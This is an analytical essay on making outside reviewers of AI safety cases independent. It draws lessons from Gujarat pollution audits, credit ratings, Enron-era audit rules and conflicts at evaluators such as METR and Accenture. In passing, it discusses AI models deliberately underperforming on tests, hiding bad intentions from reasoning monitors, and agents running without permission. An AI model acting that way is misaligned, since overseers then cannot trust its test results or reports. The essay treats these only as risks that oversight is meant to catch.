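Charging investors again would not necessarily solve the problem. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Its customers wanted those bonds, and better ratings helped them get around the rules on holding risky ones. If a bank wants to use M, the invented chat model, and needs a review to satisfy its regulator, it might likewise prefer a lenient one.

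### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of a remedy comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 its most polluting factories have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the regulator. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for a false report, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when the required measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

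Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half of the factories at random and made four changes there:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
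- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fund paid auditors between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on how well their readings matched those repeat checks.

The other factories kept the old system, and near the end of the study the colleges made unannounced checks there as well. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

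Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings across all pollutants as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the factories in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting better people.

The same figures give a rough likelihood ratio for an audit pass, if we assume that the colleges' readings were correct and that auditors passed every reading truly within the limit. On these assumptions, auditors under the old system also passed about 65% of the readings over the limit, so a pass had a ratio of only about 1.5, the same as for a developer that can try five versions of a test and report one pass. Under the new system, auditors passed about 14% of the readings over the limit, and the ratio rose to about 7.

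Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Honest reports gave the dirtiest factories more reason to clean up than the others, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, mainly for factories far above the limit.

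### A package that can't be taken apart

The effects of the four changes can't be separated, because every factory in the new system got all of them. The sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues also thought that some of the changes would do little alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat checks. If auditors were paid more but their work wasn't checked, they might just have kept the extra money. If they were assigned randomly but paid the old price, the fee would not have covered the cost of measuring.

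Some evidence suggests that the bonus for accuracy had an effect. Reported pollution jumped at the factories in the new system when the bonus began, at the start of the second year, but not at the other factories. The researchers had not assigned the bonus at random, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the jump. A regulator who copies only the cheapest part of the package, such as a pooled fund, can't count on the same result.

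The experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors had it run longer. They tentatively estimate a cost of about $1,300 per factory and a benefit of $7,300.

AI would be a harder case. Two competent reviewers may honestly disagree about a safety case, whereas a college could measure the same chimney again and compare the numbers. The closest equivalent to remeasuring would be for a second team to repeat a random sample of a reviewer's tests on the same version of the model. A regulator could also plant a known fault in a test system and see whether the reviewer finds it. AI has far fewer qualified reviewers than the 42 audit firms Gujarat had in the first year of the experiment, and these reviewers need time to learn how a developer works. For complicated settings, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor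 for longer than a year.

### Why the United States didn't assign credit raters

Congress came close to requiring that credit rating agencies be assigned at random or by rule. In 2010 the Senate approved an amendment by Senator Al Franken under which a board would have chosen the agency for the first rating of each structured product, such as a CDO. After negotiations between the Senate and the House, Congress instead used the Dodd-Frank Act to require the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea and decide whether such a system was needed. The SEC published its study in 2012 and held a public discussion in 2013, but never set up the system.

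Opponents argued that investors would treat a rating from a government-appointed agency as an official endorsement and do less checking themselves. They also said that agencies sure of getting work would have less reason to improve, and that a board would struggle to judge which agencies were good. The last two objections are weaker if someone measures accuracy and pays more for it, as the Gujarat bonus did. But a CDO rating's accuracy may take years to establish, so the SEC would have had much less evidence to judge by than the colleges in Gujarat had. The issue also became less urgent as the crisis passed, and the SEC could easily avoid acting because the decision was left to its discretion.

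### Five ways to appoint and pay an AI reviewer

The Gujarat package changed who chose the auditor, who paid and what the auditor lost by being wrong. The main proposals for AI differ on the same points:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | What a lenient reviewer stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | The developer | The developer | Its reputation |
| Pooled levy with assignment | A regulator, partly by lot | All developers, through a fund | Future work, if someone rechecks its results |
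| Licensed private verifiers | Usually the developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Its licence |
| Government testers | The government | Taxpayers | Public trust, if it publishes its results |
| Insurers | The developer, among companies willing to insure it | The developer, through premiums | Its own money |

Having the developer pay the reviewer needs no new law, can start at once, and lets the developer pick someone who knows its systems. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, would forbid any payment that depends on the findings. It also calls for several evaluators at each company, free to say where they disagree, which would make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient reviewer.

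But a reviewer who is paid a flat fee, or nothing, may still want to be invited back. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the Forum's own standard can't prevent developers from using future access to influence reviewers. It would help if developers paid for reviews upfront and named every reviewer they had approached. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the rating agencies required issuers to pay for ratings upfront, which makes it less useful to walk away from a bad rating.

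A **pooled levy with assignment** is the closest option to what worked in Gujarat. Suppose M's developer pays 1% of the $400 million profit it expects from release into a fund. That would provide $4 million for outside review, twice what the developer spends on its own testing and safety case. A regulator would draw a reviewer by lot from those with the right expertise, since a specialist in hacking may not be able to assess biological risks. It would also pay a second team to repeat some of the work.

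The arrangement needs a law, or at least a binding agreement among developers. It also needs enough reviewers for choosing them by lot to make a difference. With only two qualified teams, each would know that it was likely to review the same developer again, and the developer could still make one team's work harder by delaying access.

**Licensed private verifiers.** Under this model, the government sets the safety results it wants and licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs) to check whether developers achieve them. Supporters say private experts understand the technology better than an agency does and can update their standards faster. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, compares it to an independent crash test. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) points out that drug companies and aircraft makers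 don't have the final say on their own products.

Legislators have taken up the idea. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a pilot scheme with up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. A California bill that would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits failed.

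The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research group, objects in AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that developers would typically choose and pay the IVO under these plans. Competition would then reward the IVO that developers like best. The credit-rating evidence supports this, since ratings became less accurate as Fitch gained market share. An IVO could lose its licence as well as its reputation, but auditors in Gujarat could lose their certificates too, and many still filed false reports. The problem is how the IVO is appointed, so lawmakers could keep the licence and have the overseer assign the IVO.

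A government agency that tests models doesn't depend on a fee from the developer and can use classified information about weapons. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) says the companies may supply versions with fewer safeguards, which helps testers see what a model can do.

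Outsiders can judge such testing only if they know what it consists of. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the government would not publish its framework for evaluating models, although it had gone over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. A coalition letter published by ARI (2026) asked the President to release it. A government may also want its own country's developers to succeed, which gives it a conflict of interest even if they don't pay it. Public inspection is not always better than private audit. A court in Gujarat introduced private audits because government inspections seemed to have failed.

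**Insurers.** LawAI's alternative to IVOs is to make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the danger must pay the resulting claims, whereas a rating agency doesn't have to cover investors' losses when a AAA bond defaults. Suppose M has a 2% chance each year of causing a $200 million claim. The insurer must charge at least $4 million a year to break even, and a safeguard that halves the chance would save the developer $2 million a year. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) compares this to the discounts that car insurers offer safe drivers.

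### Where insurance runs out

Insurers can set such a price only if they can tell a careful developer from a careless one. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for permission to limit what they pay for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. A LawAI blog post by someone who works for an AI insurance company raises the possibility that insurers might reduce their losses by fighting claims in court instead of preventing harm.

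Catastrophes are a more basic problem, because an insurer with $5 billion can't lose more than $5 billion, even if the disaster costs $500 billion. If the yearly chance is one in 1,000, the insurer's expected loss is at most $5 million, while the expected damage is $500 million. The premium therefore reflects about 1% of the expected damage. The insurer would also have no past catastrophes to use in estimating the chance, and would learn little from years without a claim.

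Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure these disasters instead and charge developers a compulsory fee for each large training run. The fee would depend on computing power, which is easy to measure. If it depended only on computing power, careful and careless developers would pay the same for runs of equal size, so the fee would give them a reason to train smaller models but not to improve their safeguards.

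Another proposal is for AI companies to insure one another. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani and two co-authors, 2026) describes a mutual insurer that would enforce standards and have companies examine each other's incidents. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) similarly argues that companies sharing the cost of a disaster would have reason to watch one another, and notes that many large American law firms already insure themselves this way. Rivals have the expertise that ordinary insurers lack, but they also share an interest in lenient rules, and a large enough disaster could bankrupt them all.

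Insurance is therefore more promising for frequent, limited harms, such as faulty code or bad advice, than for the catastrophic risks in a frontier safety case. For catastrophic risks, the Gujarat evidence supports using a reviewer whom the developer neither chooses nor pays directly, and having a second team check the reviewer's work. Licensed verifiers could do the reviews and government testers could recheck them, which would avoid the need for a new public agency large enough to do both.

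## Keeping the reviewer independent: audit rules applied to AI evaluators

Even if the developer doesn't choose or pay a reviewer, the reviewer may still hope for a job there, own its shares, sell it other products or services, or have friends on its staff. Financial auditors have long had rules about such ties. Many of the current rules were introduced after Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001.

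### What the auditor stood to lose at Enron

Enron hid debts and exaggerated its profits, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. A dispute over the accounts could therefore have cost Andersen about twice the audit fee.

Andersen's auditors also had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters, and Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen. Carl Bass, an internal expert at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's accounting, and in 2001 Andersen removed him from Enron matters after Enron complained.

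Enron's $52 million was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so the firm had little reason to risk its reputation for one client. But the career of the partner in charge of the audit depended on keeping Enron happy. Similarly, an organisation that reviews AI safety cases can get little of its revenue from any one developer while its individual reviewers still depend on that developer for their careers.

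### The rules and the threat behind each

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, and the SEC wrote the detailed rules on auditor independence. The European Union tightened its own rules in 2014, and the changes took effect in 2016.

| Rule | Threat | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on consulting | The auditor wants to keep other business, or ends up checking its own work | Bans bookkeeping, designing financial software and several other services | Bans a similar list, and caps fees for other services at 70% of the average audit fee over three years |
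| Rotation | The auditor grows too close to the client | The lead partner leaves after five years | Partners leave after seven years, and the whole firm usually after ten |
| Cooling-off | The auditor hopes for a job with the client | A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officer worked on its audit in the previous year | A lead auditor waits two years before taking a senior job with the client |
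| Appointment by an audit committee | Managers replace a strict auditor with a lenient one | Independent directors hire, pay and oversee the auditor | The committee recommends at least two firms, and shareholders decide |
| Public inspection | Nobody outside the firm sees poor work | A national inspector visits the largest firms every year and others at least every three years | National authorities inspect auditors of large listed companies at least every three years |

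EU countries can let a company keep its audit firm for up to 20 years if it invites other firms to bid, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly.

The SEC also applies a general test, because no list can cover every tie. An auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor couldn't judge impartially. The SEC considers whether the auditor shares an interest with the client, checks its own work, acts as the client's manager or advocates for the client. People working on the audit, their spouses and their dependants can't own the client's shares, and the fee can't depend on the findings.

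An American listed company can dismiss a strict auditor, but it must announce any change of auditor within four business days and describe any recent disagreements over the accounts. The departing auditor then writes a public letter saying whether the company's description is right.

In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms. It is funded mainly by a levy on listed companies. Its independence has limits. In 2019 the SEC fined the audit firm KPMG $50 million, partly because KPMG had used confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB was about to inspect, which it got through former PCAOB staff. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. The Senate left this out of the final law, but the PCAOB's chair resigned that July at the request of the SEC's chairman, and the SEC cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by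 about 9%.

### Do consulting fees spoil audits?

The evidence for the best-known rule is weak. In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) used fees that American companies began disclosing in 2001. Companies that paid their auditors relatively more for services other than auditing were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts. They also had larger discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. Both can be signs that managers are adjusting profits and the auditor is letting them.

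In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied a different outcome, the warning that auditors are supposed to give investors when a company may not survive the next year. Managers dislike these warnings, so an auditor afraid of losing consulting work should give fewer of them. They found no significant link between consulting fees and the chance of a warning among financially distressed companies.

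The two results can both be right, because an auditor might let a client adjust its profits slightly but refuse to hide a likely bankruptcy. However, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) found that the first result depended on how researchers measured accruals, and that the evidence of inflated profits disappeared once they adjusted for each company's performance. A 2004 study by Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz found fewer later corrections to the accounts of companies that had bought tax advice from their auditors, perhaps because the auditors knew the business better.

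These findings don't show that the ban was a mistake, because the studies estimate an average across many ordinary audits, and a few disastrous ones would hardly change it. An AI regulator oversees only a handful of frontier developers and cares most about the rare disaster, so a weak average effect should give it little reassurance. But the studies are evidence against treating every commercial tie as proof of a bad review.

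### Rotation and inspection

The case for rotating individuals is somewhat stronger. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used Chinese data on the corrections auditors required before companies published their accounts. Auditors required more corrections in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year. The outgoing partner may have been more careful because someone else was about to see the work.

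Replacing the whole firm is more expensive, and the new firm has to learn the client's business. In a 2003 report by Congress's audit office, nearly all of the largest audit firms expected the first year's costs to rise by more than 20%. The firms had an interest in saying so, since they would have lost clients. But Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) studied Italy, where rotation had long been compulsory, and found that audits were worse in the first three years after a change of firm.

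Some of the best evidence supports inspecting auditors. Several countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors who had clients listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016) compared these auditors with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of adjusting profits. Countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways, but the result agrees with the Gujarat experiment, where repeat measurements helped keep auditors honest.

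Inspection hasn't made audits reliably good, though. The PCAOB found that 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024 had serious gaps in their evidence. It picks many of the riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Forbidding a tie has drawbacks, so organisations often disclose it instead and leave readers to allow for it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested disclosure with jars of coins. Volunteers saw each jar briefly from a distance and estimated its value after receiving a suggestion from an adviser who could look more closely. The volunteers earned more when their estimates were accurate. Some advisers were paid on the same basis, while others earned more when the volunteer's estimate was too high.

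| Adviser's pay | Average suggestion | Average final guess |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards accuracy | About $16 | About $14 |
| Rewards high guesses, and the estimator isn't told | About $20 | About $17 |
| Rewards high guesses, and the estimator is told | About $24 | About $18 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3. But their advisers had added another $4, so the estimators' final guesses were even higher, and they earned less than those who hadn't been told.

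Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Advisers who expect the listener to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel less guilty about giving biased advice, because the listener has been warned.

Reviewing a safety case differs from the coin-guessing experiment, in which the volunteers were strangers with no reputation to protect and the advisers could not refuse the conflict of interest. In a later set of experiments, *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict. Advisers who would have to disclose it turned it down more often, so that they could report having none. Disclosure is therefore more promising for ties a reviewer can realistically avoid, such as a consulting contract, than for those a reviewer can't, such as a long friendship.

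### Anthropic's criteria and Accenture

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that such evaluators need expertise in assessing frontier models, including the ways tests can mislead. It said they should also be independent, meaning that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

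Accenture, the consulting company Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, fits the second criterion badly. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

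Buying a client's product as an ordinary customer doesn't disqualify an American auditor, so Accenture's use of Claude Code might be acceptable by itself. But Accenture also helps other businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it and Anthropic announced a joint business group to sell them services based on Claude. A finding that Claude was unsafe could lose Accenture sales, and its evaluators might have to test safeguards that its own consultants installed. The SEC's rules would almost certainly forbid an auditor from having a joint business like this with its client.

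The size of the fee would not show whether the reviewer is independent. Even if Anthropic paid Accenture the whole $1 billion, the $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Enron accounted for a similarly small share of Andersen's revenue. Faculty is much smaller than Accenture and could depend on Anthropic far more, so a regulator should ask for Faculty's figures and how the people in charge are paid.

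Anthropic acknowledged this weakness when it announced the partnership, saying that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither source yet existed. The admission is credible because it goes against Anthropic's interest. But it doesn't make Accenture more independent, and the coin experiment is a reason not to count the disclosure as a safeguard.

### Seven kinds of evaluator compared

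Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also accepts payment from developers. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says it generally asks for a fair market price. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and it refuses grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a developer take no part in evaluating it. These rules resemble an auditor's, except that nobody inspects Apollo Research to check whether it follows them.

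In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor, along with METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns that stake, Goodfire would have a reason to be hard on OpenAI, which is less worrying to a reader who fears a lenient review. But OpenAI could use the stake to dismiss an unfavourable finding, and Goodfire would be a poor choice to review Anthropic.

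The table applies the auditors' tests to the main evaluators in late 2026. A dash marks a point that a regulator would need to ask the evaluator about.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Equity or other business with a developer | Staff movement and social ties | Funders' holdings | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors and public bodies | Free use of developers' models | A former OpenAI employee on staff; an evaluator in job talks with Anthropic; friends at developers | Some donors have invested in Anthropic | The developer |
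| Apollo Research | Usually the developer | Refuses other grants and investments from those it evaluates | Staff with a financial interest step aside | – | The developer |
| SecureBio | – | – | – | – | The developer |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Joint business based on Claude | – | Has shareholders, not donors | Either company |
| Transluce | – | – | A co-author of its report on GPT-4o had consulted for OpenAI | – | The developer |
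| Goodfire | – | Anthropic invested in 2025 | – | Anthropic is itself a funder | The developer |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | The UK institute also funds METR | Senior UK staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | The state may want its own developers to succeed | The developer, where testing is voluntary |

The last column has almost the same entry throughout, because developers mostly admit these evaluators by choice.

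A dash in the table does not imply wrongdoing, and METR's row is the longest partly because METR has disclosed so much. Counting entries is therefore a poor way to score evaluators, just as counting defeaters is a poor way to score a safety case.

### Gaps in the evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has a checklist called AEF-1 for deciding whether an evaluation is independent. It covers whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman objects that this misses people who have just left a developer, recently consulted for one or are about to join one. Scientific journals usually ask about past years too. PNAS, for example, asks about the previous 48 months.

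One evaluator in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. METR disclosed this but answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, as the wording allowed. American accountants in that position must report the talks and step off the audit until the talks end. This is the clearest breach of auditors' standards in the table, and one of the easiest to prevent.

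An OpenAI employee moved to METR and worked on evaluations for a METR report that covered OpenAI. Under American audit rules, an auditor who used to work for a client can't help audit any period when he worked there, but may audit later ones. The employee seems to have left OpenAI in 2025, and the report assessed February and March 2026, so those rules would probably have allowed him to work on it. Bak-Coleman's complaint that the report's checklist didn't mention the earlier job is still fair.

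AEF-1 also forbids the developer under review from controlling the evaluator. It doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from doing so, but it does require disclosure of a competitor's shares.

### The dispute over METR

METR has reviewed more of the safety cases discussed here than any other outsider. METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. But AI companies give it a significant amount of free computing, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

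Soon after Amodei's commitment, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it isn't meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw.

Gyges's argument about independence relies largely on METR's own statements. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI developers. Gyges argues that an accountant who has lived with or dated someone at the client would generally count as conflicted, and that METR would probably have to step aside under such rules.

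The comparison is broadly right. The SEC's specific rules cover spouses, partners who live together and close relatives, while friendships and past relationships fall under the general test. In 2016 the audit firm Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle two such cases, one involving a partner who had become too friendly with a client's finance chief and the other a partner who had a romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer. But the rules apply to the people on a particular audit and those who can influence it, so METR could often comply by choosing a different team, unless people throughout the organisation have such ties.

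Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, is more concerned with donors. He describes a circle in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between all three. He quotes METR's own policy, whose test, close to the SEC's, is whether a "reasonable person" outside METR would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details of a conflict.

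Some of METR's donors have a financial interest in AI developers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR, distributes mainly Jaan Tallinn's money. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, whose foundation Schmidt Sciences also supports METR, invested in the same round. METR doesn't accept donations from developers' employees, but this rule doesn't cover investors.

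This tie is probably weaker than a direct fee. METR has many donors, and the tie would influence a report only if one of them wanted leniency and METR knew it. Several donors also give because they fear a catastrophe from AI, so they might prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one. METR could reduce doubts about its independence by publishing which large donors own shares in the developers it reviews, and what percentage of its income each provides.

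METR's need for access is a more serious problem, and METR has described it frankly. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its private information. METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

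Together, these choices could make the public report milder than one by an inspector with a legal right of access, though each is defensible, as was each of Anthropic's choices in its staff survey. METR stands by its conclusions and says the companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

METR's published work is evidence of its independence, since a captured reviewer would hardly have criticised the evidence in Anthropic's August report so harshly. But METR also accepted the "low" rating, which is what matters most to Anthropic. An honest reviewer would criticise the evidence and still accept the rating if the rating was right, but a reviewer anxious to keep its access might do the same.

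### Too few staff and no power to stay

METR's website lists 25 technical staff besides its leaders. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, a large number for such a small organisation. Money isn't the immediate obstacle, since METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. That would fund 142 researchers for a year if each cost $500,000.

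Gyges's point about authority is the strongest of the three. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisors for findings it dislikes, but Anthropic can end METR's access. American law also makes a senior examiner who has worked mainly on one bank wait a year before taking a job there. METR's staff would need a similar waiting period in their contracts.

METR didn't always claim such a role. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, and that it didn't need to be an auditor to succeed. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is more ambitious, and Gyges's criticism applies mainly to that. METR can be a useful critic without being a regulator, but its presence inside Anthropic doesn't prove that anyone could stop a dangerous decision.

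### Would strict rules leave anyone to do the work?

The usual objection to applying audit independence rules to AI evaluators is that few people can assess a frontier model, and most of them have worked for a developer or know people who do. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, explains in a forum post that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. METR therefore has to compete with developers for staff.

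Auditing has also had a shortage of independent reviewers. Andersen's collapse left four large firms, and a multinational that buys consulting from two of them may have only the other two to choose from to audit it. Even fewer people are qualified to evaluate AI, and an inexperienced evaluator with no ties to developers might miss the most important fault in a safety case.

A rule excluding recent employees could cover every frontier developer or only the one whose model is under review. Suppose 100 people could review M, the invented chat model, and 60 of them have worked for a frontier developer in the past four years, including 15 for M's developer. Excluding all 60 would leave 40 reviewers, while excluding only the 15 would leave 85. The narrower rule makes more sense if the main fear is leniency, because someone who worked for a rival has less reason to favour M. That reviewer would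 still have to disclose the rival job and sell any shares in the rival.

The rules can also let people with ties to the developer share what they know without deciding the outcome. Bak-Coleman mentions that two American heart associations let experts with relevant industry ties discuss a medical guideline but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. In M's case, a former employee could explain how the training system works and where its logs might be misleading, while people without such ties would decide the risk rating and sign the report.

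Several of the rules for auditors would exclude hardly any AI evaluators. An evaluator discussing a job with a developer can step aside until the talks end. METR could move its embedded staff between developers every few years, which would keep their expertise in use and let a successor see each person's work. Developers could also promise to announce when an evaluator's work ends early and to let the evaluator publish its own account of why, as listed companies must do with their auditors.

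## Obtaining access and dealing with withheld evidence

Even a reviewer with no ties to the developer can judge only what the developer hands over. If a regulator chose the reviewer of M, the invented chat model, at random and paid the fee from a pooled fund, M's developer could still provide only the finished safety case. Developers have some good reasons to keep details from the public, so most outside reviews rest partly on evidence that readers can't see.

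### What a reviewer needs to see

The access a reviewer needs depends on the claim. For M, it might look like this:

| Claim about M | What the reviewer needs | What the reviewer must otherwise take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks dangerous answers | M with the filter on and off, and the original test answers | The testers were skilled and counted correctly |
| Every request passes through the filter | Server logs for every route to M | The developer knows all the routes |
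| M did not underperform on purpose | M's full written reasoning, and records of how training shaped it | The reasoning reflects what M was doing |
| The safety case includes every relevant test | A list of all tests, and private talks with the staff who ran them | Nobody left out a bad result |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors see more than the model itself, including training processes, governance records and how the company divides its computing power, and that they interview staff.

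### A checklist and one interview

METR began its first full review of an Anthropic risk report, the pilot of October 2025, with unusually good access to documents. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the report with and without its planned redactions, a draft of its own internal review, and samples of its test data.

METR also asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and explain why. The assumptions included these:

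- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on tests at any point in its training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have detected it.
- METR's access was good enough to bring out roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen.
- Anthropic had told METR everything that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's abilities might be.

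If a company has confirmed in writing that it is withholding nothing essential, keeping quiet about an awkward result becomes a lie, and its own staff may notice. METR therefore asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers. It also got permission to interview employees who had not read them, to see whether their accounts matched. METR managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. That is very little evidence, but later reviewers could use the same method with more people.

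METR's follow-up questions were more productive. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its reasoning, where monitors would look for them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An honest answer to a checklist can still be wrong, so the reviewer should ask for the evidence behind the most important answers.

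METR published the checklist but not Anthropic's answers. It also could not directly verify some of Anthropic's figures, such as how much more computing power had effectively gone into the newer model, so a reader who accepts those figures is trusting Anthropic as well as METR.

### Redactions and omissions

Anthropic asked METR to comment on the pilot report's redactions as well as its argument. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added some information about one of the redactions.

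METR used the same criteria in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and was finished in March. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public report, four to protect intellectual property and one for "public safety reasons". METR accepted all five removals, with small reservations. It thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside, and that the "public safety" label should also have mentioned operational security.

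With this kind of check, readers know that someone outside the company has compared the stated reason with the hidden text. But the check covers only what Anthropic had written into the report and then removed. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions privately, and METR did not assess whether those answers belonged in the report.

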